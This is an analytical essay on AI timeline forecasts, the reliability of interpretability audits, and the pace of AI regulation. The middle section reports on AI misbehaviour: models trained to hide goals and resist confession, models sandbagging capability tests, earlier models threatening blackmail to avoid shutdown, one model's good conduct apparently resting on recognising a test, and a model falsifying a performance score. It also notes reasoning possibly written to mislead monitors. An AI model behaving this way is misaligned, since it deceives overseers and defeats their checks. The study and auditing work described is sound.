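Amodei's best-known miss, his 2025 prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, was wrong for the industry as a whole, though he says it came true at Anthropic. In his defence, he said that AI writing 90% of the lines is a weaker claim than AI doing all of today's programming tasks, which is in turn much weaker than a 90% fall in demand for programmers. He had predicted only the first. The distinction is reasonable, but it would have been more useful in the original prediction, which people could hardly have tested without knowing whose code he meant.

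An older prediction by Amodei did better. In 2023 he expected that within about three years it would be hard to tell a model from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel, who had heard the original prediction, considered it basically accurate, although Patel had expected a system that good to automate much more office work. Mowshowitz thought a model was still very easy to recognise, but that it conversed about as well as such a person on most topics. In both cases, Amodei was closer about what models could do than about how much they would change the economy. Powerful AI may arrive inside one company, so skill at predicting what models can do matters more for forecasting its arrival.

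### Medians that move both ways

Metaculus forecasters have repeatedly changed direction on general AI. Their median on *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved from 2040 in October 2022 to April 2030 by February 2025. It then rose to July 2032 by August 2025 and June 2033 by October 2025, before falling to November 2030 in October 2026. That is seven months later than the February 2025 median, despite the progress in between. The median on weakly general AI, a question Anthony (2020) wrote for the site, moved by only about six weeks between October 2025 and October 2026.

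Individual forecasters have also tended to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares people who have published at least two dates for similar milestones. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and Wildeford moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since anyone who expects to be persuaded next month should already have changed their mind. The synchronised revisions suggest that forecasters are reacting to the same few model releases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

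### What skill with benchmarks can show

To predict when powerful AI will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate how fast AI is improving and how much improvement is still needed. Benchmark predictions test only the first estimate. One estimate can be much more accurate than the other, as *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, shows. Cotra estimated how much computation AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how quickly companies would obtain it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing that progress would come from computing power, but considers her date in the 2050s about twenty years too late.

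Small errors in an assumed growth rate can shift a forecast by years. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computing power as the best model of 2020. AGI would arrive in 2053 if effective computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, and in 2035 if it grows 6-fold a year. AGI has not arrived, so judgments of Cotra's forecast compare it with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong.

Direct tests of arrival dates are rare and weak. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 October 2026. It didn't arrive, but a forecaster who had given it 1% should gain credibility over them by a factor of only 1.3 (99/75). The Olympiad result favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7, but on a narrower question. A better test comes in early 2027, the end of the period in which Anthropic officially predicted powerful AI. If it has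 arrived by then, Anthropic would gain a great deal of credibility over the Redwood Research author who gave this a 6% chance. If it hasn't, that author would gain only a little over Anthropic.

Forecasters' track records justify some corrections. Panels that have underestimated progress on benchmarks several times probably underestimate the pace of AI progress in general, and forecasters who have just made a large revision are probably too sure of their new date. We can't work out from either correction how far today's models are from powerful AI.

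### The chance of arrival after 2036

For anyone hoping for a decade, the probability of a late arrival matters more than the median.

| Forecast | Milestone | Chance of arrival after 2036, or never |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 2026 | Powerful AI | About 10% at most |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | TED-AI | About 24%, before his November revision |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI | About 25% |
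| Ord, July 2026 | Transformative AI | Slightly over 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task | Between 50% and 90% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, on its definition | Over 60% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, on its definition | At least 80% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every occupation | About 90% |

The institute's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100. Without that assumption the chance is 20%, which implies at least an 80% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2036. The AI Futures Project's November probabilities run only to the end of 2027, so they don't cover 2036.

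Differences in definition explain only part of this gap. If powerful AI comes five years before the institute's AGI, and we spread the experts' probabilities evenly between the dates they gave, the chance that it arrives after 2036 is still about 76%. If AI also progresses twice as fast as they expect, so that every wait from 2026 is half as long, the chance is still about 60%. Even after both corrections, the experts' forecasts make a decade more likely than not, while Amodei's forecast makes it very unlikely.

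The experts gave their answers before METR's report, and they have so far changed their minds slowly. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose only 0.2 points on a ten-level scale. If the institute asked its AGI question again in the same words, the change in the experts' median answer would show whether the evidence from Anthropic persuades people who had not already expected rapid progress.

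## How close is interpretability to a dependable safety check?

Amodei announced a goal for Anthropic that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, years before he expects the full scan. Researchers have since used interpretability to learn things about models that the models' answers didn't show. But when researchers compared auditing methods on 56 models, tools that look inside a model mostly did worse than better ways of questioning it. None of the main experiments measured how often the tools that look inside models miss faults that nobody had deliberately planted.

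### What "reliably" would require

A safety check can miss a fault or raise an alarm about a model that has none. A company that wants to rely on the check needs to know how often each happens. Suppose one new model in twenty has a serious hidden fault. The table shows what the company could then learn from a scan, for three invented pairs of rates.

| Faults found | False alarms on sound models | Chance of a fault after a clean scan | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
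|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.5% | 83% |

A clean result from a scan that finds half of all faults lowers the risk of a fault from 5% to 2.8%, which is useful but not very reassuring. False alarms barely change the risk that remains after a clean result, but they matter a lot when the company has to decide whether to delay a product. If the scan flags 10% of sound models, about two alarms in three are false even when it finds 90% of faults, and staff will soon get used to explaining alarms away.

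Establishing such rates takes many tests. If a scan finds every fault in 29 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of faults of that kind. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, we would need 299 tests without a miss.

The faults in the tests also have to resemble the ones that matter. Researchers usually plant a fault and ask others to find it, so that they know the right answer. But a planted fault may leave clearer traces than one that emerged gradually from ordinary training, so a good score on planted faults may overstate how well the tools would find the others.

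### Hunting for planted faults

Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025. One team trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei wrote that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability. Since only some did, the game showed that interpretability can help find a hidden objective, but not that it is necessary. The game also tested only one model, and the teams couldn't repeat it once they knew the answer.

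Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each audit afresh. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior was favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was inventing citations when asked about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behavior from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one.

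The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a lightweight model. It could chat with each model and, in most runs, use one other tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the investigator could use | Runs in which it found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that starts many texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
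| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of test conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to produce many varied prompts, and none examines the internals of the model under investigation. Tools that do examine or change those internals helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points for models with the stronger training.

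The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The investigator found their hidden behavior only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows whether future models with hidden faults will be more like these or the easy ones.

Even the 58% is generous, because a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. The benchmark also can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a sound model, since all 56 models had a hidden behavior. There is some evidence that false alarms would be a problem. When the investigator altered models to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. And because the benchmark has only 14 different behaviors, even a perfect score would show only that the method misses no more than 19% of such behaviors,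 at the same 95% confidence.

### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

Part of the problem was that the investigator did not always make good use of the evidence it had. With one group of models biased against AI regulation, it found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with them. It succeeded in 8 of 16 when it was given active features from a sparse autoencoder, which included AI governance and criticism of government. With a model that tended to cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder also produced relevant features, about programming competition formats, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same features.

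However, other tools did better even in the regulation case. The investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and in 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools. Across the whole benchmark, sparse autoencoders helped little. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made them a lower priority in 2025, because simpler techniques that needed fewer resources worked better.

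One of these simpler techniques is the probe, a small classifier trained to recognise one thing, such as a harmful request, from a model's internal activity. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works. But training a probe requires examples of what it should detect, so probes are good at watching for known problems and poor at discovering unanticipated ones, which a general scan would have to do.

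### How much circuit tracing explains

The Dallas circuit has held up in tests. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the model answered Sacramento when they replaced the Texas features with California ones. They also found that the model used a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one, so even this simple answer had more than one cause.

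One circuit-tracing method gave researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It traces circuits in a replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million features. The imitation is imperfect, so each circuit graph contains "error nodes", which stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce and can't be interpreted. The method also doesn't explain the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, but takes them as given. Even in the successful cases, the researchers say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

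A 25% success rate may be enough to investigate a fault that shows up often. If each prompt has an independent 25% chance of giving a useful result, ten prompts give a 94% chance of at least one. But failures are unlikely to be independent, because if the method can't trace a kind of reasoning on one prompt, it probably can't on the next. If a fault appears on only one rare prompt, the investigator has just one chance to trace it, and only if someone has found that prompt.

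### Words that a model doesn't write

The most promising result of 2026 came from a method that explains models less completely. In July, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens. The lens lists words that a model is disposed to output, whether or not it ever outputs them.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, *h*, for every token. To interpret *h* at some middle layer, the researchers measure how a tiny change in it would alter the final layer's numbers, for the current token and all later ones. They average these effects over a thousand varied prompts and put the result in a matrix, *J*. The lens is then

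word probabilities = softmax(*U* × norm(*J* × *h*))

where norm rescales the numbers, *U* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final numbers into a score for each word, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because it removes effects that are specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to say a word.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments to check that these words affect the model's answers. When asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens before it answers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. When they removed the strongest of these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently but could hardly do any multi-step reasoning.

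The researchers then applied the lens to a well-known test in which Claude, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some earlier models threatened to blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns for these words and related ones, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behavior may therefore have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

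This is the kind of mistake that Amodei wants interpretability to catch, and nobody had planted it. The evidence is still weaker than it looks, because removing a pattern from a model can do other damage. In his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), Nanda warns that errors in the lens probably matter more when researchers use it to alter a model than when they use it only to read one. A useful control would be to remove an equally strong set of unrelated patterns and see whether the model still refused to blackmail anyone.

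Nanda and his team reproduced the paper's main findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He wants to use the lens when auditing Google's Gemini models, mainly to suggest explanations he might not have thought of. He doesn't expect it to flag everything important, expects many false positives, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any particular investigation. He says basically no existing interpretability technique does better.

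In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in these patterns, Claude kept writing in Spanish but named the language as French. A harmful tendency that works as automatically as grammar might not appear in the lens either.

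Amodei's condition that companies keep the scan separate from training is also becoming harder to meet. Anthropic trained a model on what to say if somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved less dishonestly in tests, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. The improvement seems real, because it largely disappeared when researchers removed the patterns behind those words. But if companies train models this way, finding "honest" in the lens will be weaker evidence that a model is honest, because the training is designed to put it there.

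### Use in decisions to release a model

Anthropic has applied the lens to a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model had to improve a system's performance score, but instead it edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit, which Anthropic takes as a likely sign that the model was trying to make the data look plausible. It then showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers.

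The edit was already visible in the model's behavior, so the lens helped explain a fault that auditors could find without it. Anthropic presents the case as an illustration and doesn't claim that the lens influenced the release. A scan didn't prompt OpenAI's pause after the attack on Hugging Face either.

To show that interpretability had changed a decision, a company would have to publish what it planned to do before the scan, what the scan found, and what it did afterwards. A statement in a system card that researchers used interpretability isn't enough. A scan could also lead the company to retrain the model or monitor it more closely without stopping the release, and a useful record would include such changes.

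### Why Nanda gave up on high reliability

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but in May 2025 he explained why he had changed his mind in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. To declare a model safe, researchers have to show that it isn't deceptive. They can find evidence of deception, but if they find none, they may have missed it. He asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough to rule this out.

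Nanda suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might be one with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. By the same calculation as before, it would take about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that a method misses fewer than one fault in a thousand. A superintelligence would also differ greatly from any model researchers had tested, so even that record might not apply. Nanda thinks testing a model's behavior from the outside has equally deep problems, and he objects to people who demand near-certainty from such tests but not from interpretability.

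*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older essay, goes further and argues that other methods can probably do better at anything people want from interpretability, especially countering deception. AuditBench supports this for most of its models, but the Sonnet 4.5 experiment doesn't. A behavior test can show that a model refuses to blackmail someone, but being able to remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested helps researchers find out whether the refusal depends on it.

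Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability, a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking, is probably dead. Nanda has not given up on the field, however. In December 2025, he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would choose problems on which it could measure success with today's systems. One of his examples was Anthropic's earlier work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, in which a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity worked better than complex methods.

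This makes interpretability one check among several, and a mediocre check can still be valuable if it catches faults that the others miss. Suppose behavior tests miss 20% of faults and interpretability misses 50%. If the two fail independently, only 10% of faults get past both. If interpretability finds only faults that the behavior tests also find, 20% still get past both.

AuditBench tested two methods that complement each other, although neither looks inside the model. Chat alone found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in 17 of 64. With Petri's summaries, the figures were 37 and 41. Each method succeeded in about 60% of these runs, but a company that combined the guesses from both would expect to succeed in at least 79%. A similar calculation of how well interpretability works in combination with other methods would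 be more informative than its score alone.

### What its defenders reply

One reply is that experiments with planted faults favor behavior tests. A commercial model gets far more training to appear helpful and friendly than a model built for an experiment. A reader of Nanda's 2025 post pointed out that a commercial model's writing may therefore be less trustworthy than the experiments suggest, while its internal activity may remain informative. The AuditBench results don't fit this very well, because the tools that look inside models did worst when the training against confession was strongest. But that training was still much lighter than the training a commercial model gets, so the question remains open.

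Behavior tests handle some faults badly. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game, from late 2025, in which some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors who could only question the models failed to identify them, though this doesn't show that looking inside the models would have been enough. Governance rules that depend on what a model can do will fail if the model hides its abilities.

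A more ambitious proposal would avoid having to prove that a model contains no deception. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a system from that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another reader replied that existing explanations cover only tiny parts of models, and account for only about 20 to 50% of those parts. A very capable system could also hide something in the part that people believe they understand. The idea may work eventually, but nothing suggests that it will be possible by 2027.

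Nanda's pessimism applies only to research by people, and he doesn't feel able to predict what many automated researchers might achieve. They could, for instance, inspect every feature in a model in detail, which no human team could do. But if highly reliable interpretability requires help from AI systems nearly as capable as powerful AI, it will arrive at about the same time as the systems it is supposed to check.

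### Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

Until interpretability improves, auditors can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and another model can check that text for signs of bad intentions. In his 2025 post, Nanda considered this an easier way than interpretability to make early powerful systems safer.

Reading a model's written reasoning works only if the text reflects the reasoning that produces the answer, and this is becoming less certain. The lens showed Claude working out 3² − 2 while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting, with "nine" and then "seven" appearing although neither was in the text. Dehaene and colleagues also mention earlier Anthropic research in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with its actual method. Models may also write for an audience, since they know, as Nanda told 80,000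 Hours, that someone is probably monitoring their reasoning. A future design could also reason in a form that people can't read. One specialist in controlling untrusted AI replied to Nanda that this is reasonably likely for the systems that most need to be controlled.

Today's models can't do all their reasoning internally, however. Each token gets only one pass through the layers, which is enough for perhaps two or three steps of arithmetic. A model that can take three steps per pass would have to write out intermediate results about a hundred times to work through a 300-step plan. Long, difficult plans, which are the most dangerous, should therefore leave more of a written record than short ones, although a model might word that record misleadingly. Auditors could also compare the lens output with the text. If "secretly" keeps appearing in the lens while the text describes a routine repair,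 a person should look at the code.

### When a scan might be ready

Interpretability is still a small field, though Wiblin says it has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, which could make a real difference to a field of that size if many of them worked on interpretability. Good test cases and investigators who can draw the right conclusions from evidence seem to be scarcer than computing power, which is probably not the main obstacle, at least for the newest method. Nanda found that the lens works well with as few as ten prompts of 128 tokens, which is feasible even for the largest models.

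Automation already helps researchers test interpretability tools. AuditBench compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models, running each combination 16 times, for a total of 11,648 investigations. Human teams could not have carried out nearly as many. Automated testing lets researchers find out within months if a tool that looks impressive in a demonstration doesn't help an auditor. It is less clear that AI can invent better tools or judge what a strange result means.

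If AI doubled the pace of interpretability research from the start of 2027, the three to eight years then left in Amodei's forecast for the full scan would shrink to between one and a half and four. The scan would be ready between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, which is later than the AI Futures Project's 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher but early enough on most of the slower forecasts. In September 2026, Amodei feared that AI's growing role in building its successors could outpace people's ability to understand them.

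If "by 2027" in Anthropic's lower goal means before the year begins, the published results fall well short. If it means by the end of the year, Anthropic has longer, but besides improving its tools it would have to measure both error rates on faults that resemble real ones, which takes time even with good tools. Interpretability can already give auditors leads they would otherwise miss, but it is much less likely that, by the end of 2027, a clean scan alone will be a good reason to release a model.

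### How to tell whether the 2027 goal has been met

Outsiders could test the goal with 200 models that Anthropic's auditors had never seen, half sound and half with planted faults. Several groups would make the models by different methods, including long training that let the faults develop gradually. Two sets of equally skilled auditors would have the same time and prompting tools, but only one set could look inside the models. If the auditors with interpretability found 90 of the 100 faults, their true detection rate would probably be between about 83 and 94%. If they also wrongly flagged no more than a few sound models, and the auditors without interpretability found clearly fewer faults, Anthropic could fairly claim success on planted faults.

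For faults that nobody planted, there is no list of right answers, but there is a way to estimate how long the list is. Before each release, one team would search for faults by looking inside the model and another by testing its behavior, without sharing their results. Suppose the first team finds 30 real faults and the second finds 40, with 20 on both lists. The first team has then found half of the second team's faults. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 30 faults are half of the total, which is

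30 × 40 / 20 = 60

The two teams together have found 50 faults, so about ten remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for both teams to find, as a carefully hidden one would be. The teams should therefore seal their lists and compare them a year later with the faults that users and outside researchers have found or accidents have revealed.

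Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could keep the sealed lists and check that nobody used the scan in training. Anthropic will have met its goal, in a sense that matters for safety, if interpretability finds well over half of the estimated total on several models in a row and few serious faults missing from both lists turn up later. It will have missed the goal if auditors who can look inside the hardest models still do no better than auditors who can only talk to them.

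## How long do laws, auditors and treaties take to build?

A reliable scan for hidden faults would protect the public only if somebody outside the company could demand the results and act on them. That takes a law or a treaty, and people with the skill and authority to enforce it. In comparable cases, governments have usually needed between five and twenty-five years to put both in place, though occasionally they have taken less than three. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. But as of December 2026, the most thorough outside examinations of AI companies still take place at the companies' invitation.

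### From first warning to working enforcement

In the table, enforcement counts as working once an authority began to license, inspect or fine, or had an agreed procedure for dealing with violators. For the bank rescue, the table gives the date of the first payments.

| Case | First warning or proposal | Adoption | Entry into force | Working enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection (GDPR) | January 2012: Commission's proposal | April 2016 | May 2016, applying from May 2018 | January 2019: €50 million fine on Google | 7 years |
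| EU AI Act | April 2021: Commission's proposal | June 2024 | August 2024, applying in stages until 2028 | August 2026 at the earliest: powers over general-purpose models | Over 5 years |
| US Air Commerce Act | September 1908: first passenger killed in an aeroplane | May 1926 | May 1926 | March 1927: first aircraft certificate | 18½ years |
| US Federal Aviation Agency | June 1956: two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon | August 1958 | December 1958 | December 1958 | 2½ years |
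| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1946: US plan for international control of atomic energy | 1968 | 1970 | 1972: first full inspection agreement under the treaty | 26 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | June 1974: chemists warn about CFC gases | September 1987 | January 1989 | November 1992: procedure for countries that break the rules | 18 years |
| US bank rescue | 15 September 2008: Lehman Brothers fails | 3 October 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 28 October 2008 | 6 weeks |

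Europe already had a data protection directive and national regulators when the Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The first large fine still came seven years after the proposal. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator led most of the biggest cases. Its €1.2 billion fine on Meta came five years after the rules began to apply.

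At first, nuclear inspectors mainly checked the material and sites that a country declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. Governments took until 1997 to agree on a stronger procedure that gave inspectors broad rights to look for what a country had hidden. That was 51 years after the first American plan.

### What made the fast cases fast

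Two weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, the House of Representatives rejected the Treasury's rescue plan. Share prices fell sharply, and Congress passed a revised version later that week. By 28 October, the Treasury had paid $115 billion to eight large banks. Legislators could see the damage, and the Treasury only had to buy shares in banks it already knew, without first writing technical standards or training inspectors.

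New rules for banks came out of the same crisis but took far longer. Congress restricted banks' speculative trading in July 2010, regulators finished the details in December 2013, and banks had to comply by July 2015, almost seven years after Lehman failed.

The Federal Aviation Agency had a head start because it took over the staff and rules of an existing agency. Congress also had repeated reminders of the danger. The collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people, and two more mid-air collisions followed in the spring of 1958. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol only 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The governments had agreed on a framework treaty shortly before the report, a few companies made most of the harmful gases, and those companies were developing substitutes.

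AI has some of the same advantages. Only a few companies build the leading models, and the attack on Hugging Face gave legislators an example of what can go wrong. But nobody has a safe substitute for a frontier model, and inspectors have no agreed set of tests. Within weeks of a disaster, Congress could probably order companies to stop training or to report incidents, but it could not set up a competent testing agency that quickly unless the people and methods already existed.

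Seven cases are too few to give a reliable forecast. Enforcement was working within three years in two of them. If the seven were a random sample, the true share of such fast cases could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%, at 95% confidence. But they are not random, since most are famous because they eventually succeeded. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. The measured times also depend partly on the choice of starting date. The Montreal Protocol took either 13 years or 28 months to reach signature, depending on when the count begins.

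### Europe's powers and its postponement

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Legislators worked out most of the current ones after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they can at least update a slow law for new developments while drafting it. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

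The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, were also due to begin in August 2026. The technical standards weren't ready, so the EU moved most of these duties to December 2027. It moved the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The postponement has little direct effect on powerful AI, which is covered by the rules for general-purpose models. But the reason for it is a warning, because the EU had a law, a deadline and more than two years to prepare, and still didn't have the standards needed to check products.

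### Three American states

California's legislature passed the first major American bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It took effect in January 2026, three months after he signed it and 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

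New York's RAISE Act, which also focuses on safety plans and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after legislators introduced it. Illinois went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, which requires independent audits from 2028. Newsom's veto therefore delayed the first state-mandated audits in the US by two years. Anthropic supported all three laws, according to Amodei.

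States can evidently impose disclosure duties in about two years, but the disclosures may not reveal much. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and has a separate policy of its own. He also doubts that a determined company would find it hard to game a required risk report.

Older laws and existing offices may produce results sooner. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. He alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents in which the company had lost control of its AI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court still has to rule on the case, but he already had the lawyers and the power to sue.

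### Washington

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In a June executive order, the Trump administration called for safety and security standards for new models, and by late July it had sent companies a draft. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes reports that the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and independent outside auditors, but the accord cannot be enforced in court.

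The main federal bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act. It began as part of a 269-page draft that two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released on 4 June. They split the draft into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would require large developers to report incidents, assess catastrophic risks and undergo independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). That power would cover models still inside the company, such as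 the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Obernolte's version would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. Trahan's would override only weaker state laws and would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement.

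Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both make a bill more likely to pass, but Trump could veto it. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. It would probably be hard to get that many to support more radical proposals, such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September.

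The US government has the power to control chip exports but enforces its controls poorly. Finding violators has been much harder than writing rules. The Commerce Department needed no new law to issue a rule on 16 November against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. But its agents had already spent months investigating one company, Megaspeed, for suspected smuggling, and the department restricted exports to Megaspeed only on 23 November, after newspapers had exposed the case.

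### Who would do the checking

If Congress passed an audit law tomorrow, somebody would have to examine the models. METR's study of Anthropic's research took about 27 person-weeks to answer one group of questions at one company. Amodei wants models tested for four dangers. At that rate, examining five companies twice a year for each danger would take 40 such studies, or roughly two dozen experts working full time.

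That is a tiny number by the standards of a government agency, but such experts are hard to find. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, still said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Money alone will not be enough to build an inspectorate quickly if AI companies can also hire the same few people.

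AI can do some of an auditor's work, though not yet very well. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, after OpenAI first offered two. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

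Test methods are at an early stage too. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and a METR researcher and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Each time they found several new weaknesses. A few skilled people can therefore find a lot quickly, but a law needs a standard for when auditors have looked hard enough. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers recommendations to inform such standards.

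### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, 33 days after promising to admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started. Anthropic gives only METR the widest of its three levels of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

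OpenAI, which had promised the same, took 65 days to sign its first agreements, with METR and three other organisations. The other three are Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Transluce, which studies how to evaluate them, and Goodfire, which works on interpretability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms of each agreement.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
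|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with a team of six | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
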